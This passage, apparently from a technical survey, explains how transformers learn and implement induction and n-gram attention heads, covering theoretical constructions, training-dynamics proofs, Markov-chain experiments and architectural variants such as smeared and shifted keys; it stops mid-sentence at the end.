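Rajaraman and colleagues collect preceding tokens in fewer layers by doubling the offset in each layer. With offsets of 1, 2 and 4, each position holds two, then four, then eight tokens, including its own. Three of these layers are therefore enough to match seven preceding tokens, compared with seven layers of previous-token heads. Both approaches need one more layer to do the matching.

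Their theorem gives the total as $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil$ layers, but this seems to leave out the matching layer. For $k = 1$ the formula gives one layer, while their construction for that case uses two.

If we again assume that attention depends only on position, this time in every layer before the last, then an attention-only model with one head per layer cannot match four tokens with two layers, or six tokens with three layers.

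### Several tokens in one weighted average

A single head can also combine several tokens if its weighted average preserves their order. Equal weights on the last two tokens give the same result for "a b" and "b a", but weights of 1/4 on the current token and 3/4 on the previous one give different results.

For longer contexts, the weights have to grow quickly. Weights in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3 fail because 1 + 2 = 3, so an "a" in only the third place would look the same as an "a" in both of the other two. Powers of 2 or 3 avoid this. Rajaraman and colleagues use powers of 2, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) uses powers of 3.

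The model must then compare the averages, and an ordinary dot product can select the wrong one. The table compares "a b" with each possible earlier context. Each vector lists the share of "a", then the share of "b".

| Earlier context | Vector | Dot product with "a b" | Cosine with "a b" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a b" | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| "a a" | (1, 0) | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| "b a" | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.38 | 0.60 |
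| "b b" | (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.32 |

The context "a a" has a higher dot product than the exact match because its vector is longer. Layer normalization can fix this by rescaling all the vectors to the same length, which turns the dot product into a cosine.

The margin over the closest mismatch shrinks quickly as the context gets longer. To give an exact match 99 times as much attention as the closest mismatch, the head would have to multiply the cosine by about 90 for two tokens, 14,000 for four and 100 million for eight. Both constructions therefore allow numerical precision to increase with $k$.

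The query needs an average that includes the current token, while the key needs one that starts with the previous token. Rajaraman and colleagues compute the two averages in separate layers and compare them in a third. *What One Cannot, Two Can* shows that two heads in the first layer can compute both averages, which reduces the total to two layers.

It then removes the second head by using the MLP between the layers. If $e_i$ is the embedding of the token at position $i$, the two sums before normalization are

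$$V_n = \sum_{i=1}^{k} 3^i e_{n-i}, \qquad U_n = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} 3^i e_{n-i} = V_n - 3^k e_{n-k} + e_n.$$

The attention head supplies $V_n$ for the key, and the MLP turns it into $U_n$ for the query by removing the oldest token and adding the current one. At the end of the example sequence, with $k = 2$, $V_n$ contains 9 parts "b" and 3 parts "a". The MLP removes the oldest "b" and adds the current "b", which leaves 3 parts "a" and 1 part "b", representing "a b". The MLP can identify the oldest token with a threshold because powers of 3 always give that token more than two-thirds of the total weight.

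The table compares the designs. All of them use relative position information.

| Design | Layers | Heads in the first layer | Needs an MLP and layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head per offset | 2 | $k$ | No |
| Doubling offsets | $1 + \lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil$ | 1 | No |
| Unequal weights, separate layers | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Unequal weights, two heads | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Unequal weights, rebuilt by the MLP | 2 | 1 | Yes |

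A single layer is an impractical alternative. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, for contexts of three tokens, its width plus its number of heads would have to grow almost in proportion to sequence length.

The most compact design needs a residual stream with $6S + 3$ entries for a vocabulary of $S$ tokens. For GPT-2's vocabulary, that is 301,545 entries, compared with the 768 in GPT-2 small. The construction proves that two layers can be enough, but a language model would need a version with a narrower residual stream.

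### What models trained on Markov chains learn

Rajaraman and colleagues also trained standard transformers with MLPs, layer normalization and one head per layer. Two-layer models learned chains up to order 4, and three-layer models learned chains of order 8, the highest tested. Both results exceed the limits for attention-only models, so the standard models must use their nonlinear components, attention that depends on the tokens, or some mechanism other than a $k$th-order induction head.

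The single-head models of Edelman and colleagues failed at order 2, although the limits do not rule out success there. Rajaraman and colleagues emphasize that their own models succeeded only when trained long enough, so training time may explain part of the difference. The missing MLPs may also contribute.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* provides more direct evidence of unequal weights. In a two-layer model trained on order-3 chains, the first-layer head's attention increased from offset 1 to offset 3 and fell to zero beyond that. The second layer attended to tokens whose preceding three tokens matched the end of the sequence. This attention pattern matches the construction, but it doesn't show whether the MLP rebuilds the query's average as predicted. The paper's proof that gradient descent finds an induction head covers only order 1.

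### N-gram heads in models trained on artificial languages

In a Markov chain, the experimenter sets how many preceding tokens affect the next one. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, studied a task where matching a fixed number of preceding tokens only approximates the correct prediction. They generated random automata, machines with 4 to 12 hidden states that move between states and emit a symbol at each step. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from a new automaton, and the model had to continue in the same artificial language.

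In an eight-layer transformer with one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 both attended to the previous token. Together, they can give each position information about the two tokens before it. The head in layer 5 then attended to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the last two tokens. For example, when the input ended in "n h", this head attended to whatever had followed "n h" before.

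Akyürek and colleagues call this an n-gram head. It did not seem to select tokens that the automaton had produced from the same hidden state, though we might expect it to if the model had inferred the automaton itself.

The attention patterns come from an example sequence, and the researchers did not remove the heads to measure their effect. The models' predictions provide separate support. The researchers compared them in pairs using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for completely different ones.

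A 12-layer transformer's predictions were closest, at a distance of 0.16, to those of a small network that combined counts for contexts of zero, one and two tokens. They were 0.21 from those of a model that counts what followed the last two tokens, 0.31 from those of a standard algorithm for inferring the automaton, and 0.36 from the true probabilities. The transformer may therefore combine several context lengths rather than rely only on the longest match.

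A two-layer transformer was closer to one-token matching (0.20) than to two-token matching (0.25). Two layers can in principle match any number of tokens, so this result reflects what the model learned from its 2,500 training examples rather than a limit of its architecture.

### Adding n-gram heads by hand

Akyürek and colleagues then built these heads into models. A hand-built head attends equally to every position that follows an earlier copy of the last $n$ tokens, and training adjusts only how the model uses the information from those positions. They added the heads to RetNet and GLA, two architectures that replace standard attention with recurrent updates and do worse on the automaton task.

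| Hand-built heads | RetNet accuracy | GLA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 | 0.526 |
| One token | 0.814 | 0.819 |
| One and two tokens | 0.925 | 0.929 |
| One, two and three tokens | 0.940 | 0.946 |

A transformer without these heads reached 0.926. Most of RetNet's gain came from the two-token head, while GLA gained more from the one-token head, a fixed version of ordinary induction.

The heads also helped with real text. The researchers trained language models with 340 million parameters on 7 billion tokens from web text and other sources. Replacing two ordinary layers with groups of n-gram heads of about the same size lowered perplexity from 16.55 to 15.86 in RetNet and from 16.96 to 15.82 in a Llama-style transformer.

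In GLA, heads that matched only one token reduced perplexity by 0.11, while heads for one, two and three tokens reduced it by 0.41. Longer matches therefore contain useful information about ordinary text that these models had not fully learned to use. The experiment doesn't show whether larger models, or models with more training, develop similar heads on their own.

### Encoding a pair before attention reads it

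In most of the designs above, the first layer collects tokens for later matching, but a trained model may transform the tokens before matching them. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced this process in two-layer transformers trained on order-1 chains with 10 states. They replaced the information passing along one connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed.

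A model trained on many different chains used a form of induction. Its first attention layer retrieved the previous state, and the first MLP processed this together with the current state. The second attention layer then computed its queries, keys and values mainly from the MLP's output. Ordinary induction doesn't require the MLP step.

When the training set had fewer than about 94 chains, the model memorized them instead. The same two components encoded each pair of neighboring states, but the second attention layer averaged these encodings over the whole sequence. The second MLP used this average to identify the chain and combined it with the current state to make a prediction.

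The first MLP is essential here because a nonlinear component has to respond to the combination of states in each pair, as with the pieces of "sapiens". If each pair's encoding were a sum of separate contributions from its two states, the average would depend only on how often each state occurred. It would be the same for a sequence that repeats "a b" and one that repeats "a a b b", because both contain equal numbers of each state.

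Gibson and colleagues copied the second attention layer's output from a sequence generated by one chain into a sequence generated by another. The model then predicted the next state with the first chain's probabilities, which confirmed that the average identifies the chain.

The first MLP also connects the two attention layers in the most compact construction for order-$k$ chains. But these experiments used order-1 chains, so they don't show whether trained models use this MLP to match longer contexts.

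### Evidence from language models

*In-Context Language Learning* found that adding n-gram heads to language models lowered perplexity, but it located learned n-gram heads only in models trained on artificial languages. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) studies a small language model and finds heads in the first two layers that specialize in multigrams, or patterns of several tokens. At first, the heads in both layers seem to memorize simple patterns independently. The first-layer heads later forget some of these and appear to support the second-layer heads, which specialize in more complex patterns such as nested brackets.

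The evidence for this cooperation is that K-composition scores between the two groups change together during training. These scores are computed from the heads' weights, so they indicate a possible connection but don't measure how much the model's predictions depend on it. The heads memorize patterns from the training data, whereas an n-gram head in the Markov-chain experiments counts what appeared earlier in the prompt.

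Larger models have some of the necessary parts. For example, head 0.1 of Gemma 7B spreads its attention unequally over the last few tokens. Such weights could preserve the order of the tokens, although beyond two places back they decrease with distance, while those in the order-3 toy model increase. If the weights also vary with the tokens, as they do in the content-gated heads of GPT-2 small, the order would be harder for a later head to recover. Cheng and colleagues, who measured the Gemma head, did not test whether later heads use its output to recover the order.

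Some experiments suggest that induction in language models depends on about the last three tokens, so these models plausibly match contexts longer than one token. The mechanism is much less certain than in the toy models, which have only a few heads and a task with a known best solution. A convincing test in a language model would use a prompt in which the current token appears twice earlier, but only one of those occurrences follows the same token as the current one does. If a later head favored that occurrence, and removing particular first-layer heads eliminated the preference, those heads would be supplying the longer context.

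## How training produces attention to the previous or parent token

Gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that lowers the model's prediction error, given the current values of all the other weights. This makes it surprising that training produces induction circuits, because an induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Better attention to the previous token doesn't help induction until a later head reads the previous-token head's output, and reading that output doesn't help until it contains something useful.

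A toy model with two weights shows how training can get past this. Let $u$ be the strength of a first-layer head's attention to the previous token, and $v$ the strength with which a second-layer head reads the result. If the benefit is the product $uv$, each weight grows at a rate equal to the other:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = u.$$

If both weights start at exactly zero, neither ever changes. If both start at 0.01, they grow exponentially and reach 1 after 4.6 units of time, with half of the growth in the last 0.7 units. Small starting weights can therefore be enough, but training may show little visible progress for a long time.

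In a language model, a previous-token head is useful even without an induction head, for example for joining the pieces of a word, so gradient descent may improve it for that reason first. Most theoretical papers leave out such uses and study whether training can produce the induction circuit without them. They use artificial sequences in which each token depends on one or more earlier tokens, called its parents. In a Markov chain of order 1, the parent is the previous token.

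### Learning the circuit from the output backward

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on sequences that follow the character-pair statistics of Shakespeare, except that a few trigger characters in each sequence always have the same follower. That follower changes from one sequence to the next, so the character after "a" might always be "b" in one sequence and "q" in another. Once a trigger has occurred, a model can use induction to predict its follower with certainty when the trigger appears again. A two-layer model got more than 99 percent of these predictions right when the triggers were the same in every sequence and 95 percent when they varied. A one-layer model got about 55 percent.

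Bietti and colleagues treat each weight matrix as a memory that stores pairs of vectors. To link an input vector $u_i$ to an output vector $v_j$, the matrix contains their outer product $v_j u_i^{\top}$, which turns $u_i$ into $v_j$:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^{\top}, \qquad v_j^{\top} W u_i \approx \alpha_{ij}.$$

The approximation holds if the vectors have length one and are nearly perpendicular to each other. The textbook lookup table for position vectors is a memory of this kind that links each position to the one before it.

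Gradient descent builds such sums directly. Suppose $W$ has to predict the next token $k$ from the embedding $e_z$ of the current token $z$. One step of size $\eta$ changes it by

$$\Delta W = \eta \sum_k \text{mean over } z \text{ of } \big( p(k \mid z) - \hat{p}(k \mid z) \big)\, w_k e_z^{\top},$$

where $p$ is the true probability, $\hat{p}$ is the model's prediction and $w_k$ is the vector that represents $k$ at the output. If "b" follows "a" more often than the model predicts, the step strengthens the link from "a" to "b".

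The induction circuit needs three of these memories:

| Memory | Layer | What it links |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token keys | 1 | Each position to the one before it |
| Induction keys | 2 | A token to the version of it that the previous-token head writes |
| Output | 2 | An attended token to the prediction of that token |

Bietti and colleagues froze some of the model's memories for the first 300 training steps to find out which has to be learned first. The two key memories learned nothing until the output memory had learned its associations. The output memory could learn by itself, although the model's predictions remained poor. The induction keys were easier to learn with the previous-token keys frozen than the previous-token keys were with the induction keys frozen. The circuit therefore forms roughly backward, from the output to the first layer.

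This order is possible because attention is nearly uniform at the start of training. A head with uniform attention is a very poor previous-token head, but its average includes the previous token. Suppose a 100-token sequence has the trigger "a" first at position 49, its follower "b" at position 50, and "a" again at position 100, where the model must predict "b".

At the start of training, the second-layer head averages all 100 tokens. When the right answer is "b", this average always contains at least one "b", while most other tokens are present only by chance. The extra "b" is only one part in 100 of the average, but over many sequences it is enough for the output memory to link "b" in the context to the prediction "b".

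The first-layer head at each position starts by averaging all tokens up to that position. At position 50, which holds "b", the token "a" makes up 2 percent of the average. Its mean share over all 100 positions is only about 0.7 percent, because the first 48 positions contain no "a" and later positions dilute it. If the second-layer head favors positions whose average contains "a", it attends more to "b", and the output memory can already use this extra attention. Training therefore favors induction keys that match "a" with the first layer's record of "a".

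At this point the model still performs badly because every position after the first "a" has some record of it. A stronger record of "a" at position 50 would improve the prediction, so the gradient increases the first-layer attention from position 50 to position 49. Over many sequences, the same happens at other positions, and a previous-token head forms.

The calculation also predicts that the head will form at early positions first. The signal at position $t$ is proportional to the probability that a trigger first occurs at $t-1$, divided by $t$. Triggers usually first appear early in a sequence, so early positions get most of the signal. In the experiments, the previous-token keys learned the first 64 positions much faster than later ones.

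The circuit formed more slowly when the data had few triggers, when the triggers were rare characters, or when they varied between sequences. When all the memories trained together, the model learned the ordinary character-pair statistics before it learned induction.

Bietti and colleagues prove that three gradient steps, one on each memory in the order above, can produce the circuit. The proof fixes this order in advance, so the evidence that training follows that order comes from the freezing experiments. The proof also assumes infinite data, keeps the embeddings, position vectors and value matrices at random values, and covers a single trigger at its second occurrence. In the last step, it replaces the second-layer softmax with a linear approximation.

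The proof also works only if the vocabulary size $N$ is much larger than $T^2$, where $T$ is the sequence length in tokens, because the signal for the induction keys is on the order of $1/T$ and the bound on the error is on the order of $T/N$. GPT-2 does not meet this condition, since its $N$ is about 50,000 and its $T^2$ is about a million. The experiments, with 65 characters and sequences of 256, were even further from meeting it, yet the circuit formed. Bietti and colleagues call the error bound crude, and the condition is probably a limit of the proof.

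### Why the parent token wins

The backward account shows that the first layer can receive a useful signal, but in its task the answer always comes directly after the trigger. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) studies a more general case in which the model has to discover which earlier position matters. A hidden graph, the same for all sequences, gives each position at most one parent. Each sequence has its own random table of probabilities for a child token given its parent token. The sequence ends in a randomly chosen token, and the model must predict that token's child.

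The solution is a generalized induction circuit. The first layer attends from each token to its parent, and the second layer attends to tokens whose parent matches the last token. The proof uses a simplified model in which the first layer has a separate attention score for every pair of positions and ignores what the tokens are. These scores all start at zero, and the second layer starts with a weak tendency, of strength $\beta$, to match identical tokens.

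If $S_{i,j}$ is the first-layer attention weight, gradient descent changes the score for positions $i$ and $j$ in proportion to

$$\beta\, S_{i,j} \Big( g_{i,j} - \sum_{m \le i} S_{i,m}\, g_{i,m} \Big).$$

Attention to $j$ therefore grows if $g_{i,j}$ is above the current weighted average. With $\beta = 0$ nothing would happen, as in the toy model with two weights. The quantity $g$ is

$$g_{i,j} = \text{mean over tables } \pi \text{ of } \sum_{s,s'} \frac{\pi(s' \mid s)}{\mu(s')}\, P(t_j = s,\, t_i = s') \; - \; 1,$$

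where $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, $\pi(s' \mid s)$ is the probability of $s'$ after the parent $s$, and $\mu(s')$ is the overall frequency of $s'$. The ratio is above 1 when $s$ makes $s'$ more likely than usual. So $g$ is high when the tokens at $j$ and $i$ tend to go together in the way that a parent and its child do.

When $j$ is the parent, $g$ equals the $\chi^2$ mutual information between $t_i$ and $t_j$, which measures how strongly the two tokens depend on each other and is zero if they are independent. For any other earlier position, $g$ is at most the average of two mutual informations, one between $t_i$ and its parent and one between $t_i$ and $t_j$.

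By the data processing inequality, if $A$ affects $C$ only through $B$, then $A$ can't reveal more about $C$ than $B$ does. In a Markov chain, the token two places back affects the current token only through the previous token, so it can't be more informative about the current token than the previous token is. Under the assumptions of the proof, it is strictly less informative, and the parent has the highest $g$.

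A chain with two tokens makes this concrete. Suppose that in half of the sequences, each token repeats the one before it with probability 0.9, and in the other half, each token differs from the one before it with probability 0.9. Both tokens have an overall frequency of 0.5. In the repeating sequences, each of the two matching pairs has probability 0.45 and a ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Each of the two mismatched pairs has probability 0.05 and a ratio of 0.2. For the previous token, this gives

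$$g = 2(0.45)(1.8) + 2(0.05)(0.2) - 1 = 0.64.$$

The same calculation for other distances gives these values:

| Places back | Mutual information | $g$, repeating sequences | $g$, switching sequences | Mean $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.51 | −0.51 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

When attention is equal across these four visible positions, the average of $g$ is 0.26. The previous token and the token three places back both gain attention at first. As the previous token's share grows, the average rises toward 0.64. Once the average passes 0.41, the token three places back starts to lose attention, and the previous token eventually has nearly all the attention.

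The first row shows why the proof needs an assumption about the data. If every sequence were a repeating one, the current token would have the highest $g$, and the head would learn to attend to that token. The second layer would then attend to earlier copies of the last token and predict another copy, which is a good guess when tokens usually repeat. Nichani and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that, averaged over all sequences, every token is equally likely to follow every other. Ordinary text doesn't satisfy this assumption, but its tokens rarely repeat immediately, so this failure seems unlikely there.

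Under these assumptions, training raises the attention on each parent to at least $1 - C/T$, where $C$ is a constant, and brings the model's error close to the lowest possible. The result holds for many graphs besides the Markov chain. If only every second token has a parent, the head learns to attend to the previous token at those positions and spreads its attention evenly at the others. The first-layer head in the path-finding model of Brinkmann and colleagues may behave this way, since it needs the previous token only at child nodes.

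The proof by Nichani and colleagues trains the first layer before the second, whereas in the work of Bietti and colleagues the second layer learns first. The two accounts are compatible because the simplified model of Nichani and colleagues already copies attended tokens to the output and weakly matches identical tokens before training, so its training begins at the last step of the other account.

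Other simplifications are more restrictive. Tokens and positions have perfectly separate (one-hot) representations, each head writes to its own part of the residual stream, and the data are infinite. The sequence must also be much longer than the vocabulary, whereas the proof by Bietti and colleagues needs a vocabulary much larger than the square of the sequence length, and GPT-2 meets neither condition.

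Experiments support some of the simplifications. Nichani and colleagues also trained two-layer attention-only models without fixing most of the weights at zero. The first-layer position scores came to reproduce the hidden graph, and the weights omitted from the simplified model stayed small. When each token had two or three parents, each first-layer head learned a different parent. They had no proof for this case because the heads have to become different from one another, and two heads that start with the same weights get the same gradients and stay identical.

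### Several parents and several heads

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, prove a result for tokens with several parents. The first layer of their model has one head for each distance up to a maximum. Each head learns a score for every distance, uses the same scores at all positions, and ignores the tokens' content. An MLP then selects which heads' outputs have to match, and the second attention layer averages the tokens whose selected parents match those of the token to be predicted.

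In the proof, training has three stages. The MLP learns first, and its weight on the most useful set of heads grows exponentially relative to its weights on other sets. Each head in that set then concentrates its attention on one distance. Finally, the second layer's attention becomes sharper.

The most useful set may leave out a true parent that reveals very little, because a longer match is more informative but rarer. The gradient favors the set that maximizes a modified mutual information, in which each context's contribution also depends on how often it occurs. In the two-token chain, the previous token alone scores 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32. Including the token two places back adds no information and makes matches rarer, which lowers the score to 0.64 × 0.41 = 0.26. The token two places back alone scores 0.20.

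To make the heads different, the proof assumes that each one starts with a preference for its own distance. Chen and colleagues describe this as slightly breaking the symmetry between heads, but the condition they state is much stronger. For $H$ heads, it implies that the share $S$ of attention that each head gives its own distance satisfies

$$S^{2H} \ge \frac{14}{15}.$$

With three heads, each must give at least 98.8 percent of its attention to the token at its own offset before training begins. The theorem therefore explains how training selects among fixed-offset heads and sharpens them, but not how the heads get their offsets. Chen and colleagues report similar convergence in experiments that train all the weights together.

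### Plateaus before longer matches

Edelman and colleagues observed that transformers trained on Markov chains learn in stages. The models first predict from the overall frequency of each token, then from what followed the current token earlier in the sequence, and then from longer contexts. Between these changes, the error stays nearly constant for a long time.

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) explains these plateaus for contexts of any length and vocabularies of any size. A model that uses only part of the relevant context is at a near-stationary point, where the gradient is almost zero even though a better solution exists. For example, a model that matches one token already has a previous-token head. To match two, it might need a head with offset 2 and a later head that reads its output, and neither helps much without the other. The small gradient explains why training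 slows down at such points, but it doesn't by itself determine how long a model stays there or which head changes next.

A plateau can also occur after the previous-token head is complete. *How Transformers Get Rich* analyzes a model that has to learn both an induction rule and a simple rule that outputs the token two places back. Wang and colleagues train the first layer alone until its head attends only to the previous token, then train the second layer. The model learns the simple rule quickly, while induction hardly improves for a long time and then improves suddenly.

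The delay occurs because the two rules depend on the weights differently. A single positional slope controls the simple rule, so its gradient is substantial from the start. The induction rule's score depends on the product of a query weight and a key weight. Both start near zero, as in the toy model at the beginning, so the gradient is initially small. For starting weights of size $\sigma$ and sequences of length $L$, the plateau lasts for a time proportional to $L \log(1/\sigma)$. Reducing the starting weights from 0.01 to 0.0001 would roughly double it. A sudden improvement in induction is therefore not evidence that the previous-token head formed at the same time.

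In this model, the first layer's linear position bias favors the previous token from the start, so training only has to increase the slope. With a slope of 0.01, the previous token gets about 1 percent of the attention in a long sequence, and with a slope of 5 it gets more than 99 percent. The model's inputs are random numbers instead of tokens.

The table compares the starting points of the four proofs.

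| Proof | First-layer attention learns | Already in place | Order of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bietti and colleagues | A score for each pair of positions | None of the three memories | Output, induction keys, previous-token keys |
| Nichani and colleagues | A score for each pair of positions | Weak matching and copying in the second layer | First layer, second layer |
| Chen and colleagues | A score for each distance | Heads with nearly pure offsets | MLP, first layer, second layer |
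| Wang and colleagues | One slope | A preference for the closest token | First layer, second layer |

All four proofs assume infinite data and a model trained one part at a time, so they don't guarantee the same outcome for ordinary training, which updates all the weights together on a finite sample.

They also leave out rotary position encoding. Wang and colleagues thought extending their analysis to it might be difficult. Cheng and colleagues fill part of this gap with a theorem for a simplified rotary model, but the theorem assumes that token embeddings form a cone and doesn't explain why real embeddings do.

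### When the heads form in pretraining

In real language models, these heads appear very early in training. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) examined checkpoints of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. In all three models, previous-token and induction circuits formed within the first 0.3 to 2.1 percent of training. Heads that attend mainly to the first token of a sequence formed later.

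A small percentage of pretraining is still a lot of text. Pythia 1B trained on about 300 billion tokens, so 0.3 to 2.1 percent of its training would be roughly 1 to 6 billion tokens. Percentages also make models with different training lengths hard to compare, because the same number of tokens is a smaller share of a longer run.

The results don't establish that previous-token heads form before induction heads. Xu gives a single range for both kinds of circuit. A head counts as formed when its selectivity, the ratio of its attention on the target position to a baseline for other positions, passes 100 for previous-token heads or 50 for induction heads. A previous-token head could therefore begin to specialize earlier than an induction head but pass its threshold later.

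The definition of selectivity is also unclear. With the uniform baseline Xu defines, the ratio can't exceed about 255 on the 256-token test sequences, and the two thresholds would be about 39 and 20 percent of a head's attention. But Xu reports selectivities above a million for some previous-token heads. The actual baseline must be much smaller, perhaps the average attention the head gives to other positions.

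Xu also measured how many directions a head's output covers across different prompts. The score is 1 for a head that always writes the same vector and 10 for one that spreads its output evenly over ten directions. In Pythia 1B, the score was elevated by the time previous-token head 3.5 and induction head 4.4 passed their thresholds. A high score may be an early sign of specialization, but it is ambiguous because first-layer heads in the Pythia models start at about 60, when their attention is still random.

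The theories don't predict a single order either, because the order depends on whether we measure weights or attention patterns. In the account of Bietti and colleagues, the second layer's weights begin to match tokens before the previous-token head is sharp, so the second layer could come first if we measure weights. But the induction head can't attend precisely to the right token until the previous-token head has separated that token from those after it. In the attention patterns, therefore, the previous-token head should come first or the two should sharpen together.

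With real text, the first layer may be able to learn something useful from the start, as heads that specialize in multigrams seem to do. This would simplify the order in which the layers learn. If previous-token heads develop in the same way, the circular dependence between the layers matters less than in the artificial tasks.

Which head takes on a role seems to depend partly on chance. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times from different random starting weights, on simple stories that sometimes included a code word to remember. All six runs learned to retrieve the code word, but each used different heads. Although these were not previous-token heads, the result shows that random initial differences can be enough to break the symmetry between heads, without the nearly pure offsets that Chen and colleagues assume.

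To settle whether previous-token heads form before induction heads, researchers would need to save frequent checkpoints in the first few percent of training and measure both kinds of head on the same scale. They could also remove the emerging previous-token heads at each checkpoint. If this harmed predictions before any induction head had formed, the previous-token heads would have had an earlier use. Researchers could also build the previous-token step into the model, so that the model doesn't have to learn it, and see whether induction forms sooner.

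## Building the previous-token step into the architecture

Several architectures build in the previous-token step. Some give each key direct access to the token before it, while others blend neighboring tokens throughout the network. These changes usually add very few parameters, and several recent large open models include one of them.

### Why one attention layer is not enough

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that induction needs a second attention layer unless the model is very large. A one-layer model with $h$ heads, vectors with $m$ entries and $p$ bits of precision can perform induction correctly on every sequence of $n$ tokens only if the product $hmp$ grows at least in proportion to $n$. A two-layer model can do it with $h$ and $m$ fixed and $p$ growing only with $\log n$.

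The proof imagines two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a list of bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. Alice doesn't know which one, and only she can send a message, so she has to send as many bits as the list contains. They now combine what they know into a sequence. Bob writes "?" before the bit he wants and 0 before the others, and the sequence ends in another "?". If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the sequence is

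$$0\;\; \mathbf{1}\;\; ?\;\; \mathbf{0}\;\; 0\;\; \mathbf{1}\;\; ?$$

Induction at the last "?" gives the bit after the earlier "?", which is the bit Bob wants. In a one-layer model, the key and value of each of Alice's tokens depend only on that token and its position, so she can compute her tokens' share of each head's weighted average without knowing where Bob put the "?". Sending him that share takes on the order of $hmp$ bits, and he can then finish the computation. This message can't be shorter than her list, so $hmp$ has to grow with the list's length.

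The theorem holds whatever processing follows the attention layer, but it doesn't rule out a wide one-layer model on a short prompt. One layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads with 64 entries each. At 16 bits per entry, the product is 12,288, well above the model's limit of 1,024 tokens.

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small rotary models to copy tokens from sequences of length 500. A one-layer model needed a width of at least 128, while a two-layer model succeeded with a width of 16. One attention layer with built-in mixing of neighboring tokens also succeeded with a width of 16.

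### Mixing each key with the one before it

Alice's calculation works only because each key contains information from a single position. Olsson and colleagues removed this restriction with what they call smeared keys. Each head learns one number $\alpha$, which sets the balance between the current key and the previous one:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1}.$$

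The function $\sigma$ keeps the balance between 0 and 1, and the first token keeps its ordinary key. Suppose the input is X, A, B, C, A, and the head's query and key matrices give a score of 10 to pairs of identical tokens and 0 to pairs of different ones. The table shows the scores for the query at the second A.

| $\sigma(\alpha)$ | X | First A | B | C | Second A | Attention to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
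| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | less than 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.999 |

The head in the first row is a duplicate-token head. In the last row, the same matrices produce an induction head because the key at B is now mostly A's key. The value vectors are unchanged, so the head copies B.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss at the 500th token and its loss at the 50th. In ordinary models with at least two layers, this difference rises abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error). Ordinary one-layer models never show this rise. With smeared keys, one-layer models also developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. This suggests that having to learn the previous-token step normally delays induction.

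Olsson and colleagues infer that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning. They consider this evidence medium for small models and weak for large ones, where other mechanisms could contribute. Smeared keys also let one layer respond to particular pairs of tokens, so they affect more than induction.

Smearing the keys replaces only part of what a previous-token head can do. It affects where a head attends, but it doesn't write the previous token into the residual stream, where an MLP could use it to recognize a word.

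### Shifting values as well as keys

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, extended the idea to values:

$$\hat{k}_j = \alpha_1 k_j + \alpha_2 k_{j-1}, \qquad \hat{v}_j = \beta_1 v_j + \beta_2 v_{j-1}.$$

Training can make any of these four weights negative. Xu and colleagues prove that one layer with a single head of this kind can compute an idealized induction function exactly. They compare this head with a two-layer construction adapted from Wang and colleagues, in which the first layer uses only position and the second uses only content. That construction needs vectors twice as long, and it only approximates the function because its linear position bias never gives the previous token quite all of the attention.

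In an induction task with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, a standard one-layer model had difficulty learning the rule. A one-layer model with shifted keys and values learned it perfectly, and much faster than a standard two-layer model. Increasing the standard model to four layers didn't make it learn faster. The shifts gave no advantage in memorizing which token follows a given pair, a task that doesn't require induction.

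Xu and colleagues then trained larger language models with and without the shifts. With 2.9 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, the average score on eight benchmarks rose from 36.45 without the shifts to 38.57 with them. With 19 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, it rose from 38.06 to 38.83. They ran each comparison once, on private data. At 1.5 billion parameters, they repeated the comparison with five random seeds, and the shifted version had a lower training loss every time. Extending the shifts to two or three places back didn't help.

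The learned weights make it less clear that better induction explains these gains. In the 2.9-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues counted how many of the 128 sets of keys and values favored the current token and how many favored the previous one.

| | Value favors current token | Value favors previous token |
|---|---|---|
| Key favors current token | 50 | 9 |
| Key favors previous token | 17 | 52 |

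Induction uses the previous token's key with the current token's value (the bottom left cell). Because the weights start random and independent, about 32 sets would fall in each cell by chance. Training reduced the number in the induction cell to 17 and put most sets in the two cells where the key and value come from the same token. Those 17 may still be enough to improve induction, but the model evidently uses the shifts in other ways too.

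### Token shift and short convolutions

Recurrent language models have a similar need. Instead of keeping all earlier keys and values, linear attention adds them to a matrix of fixed size:

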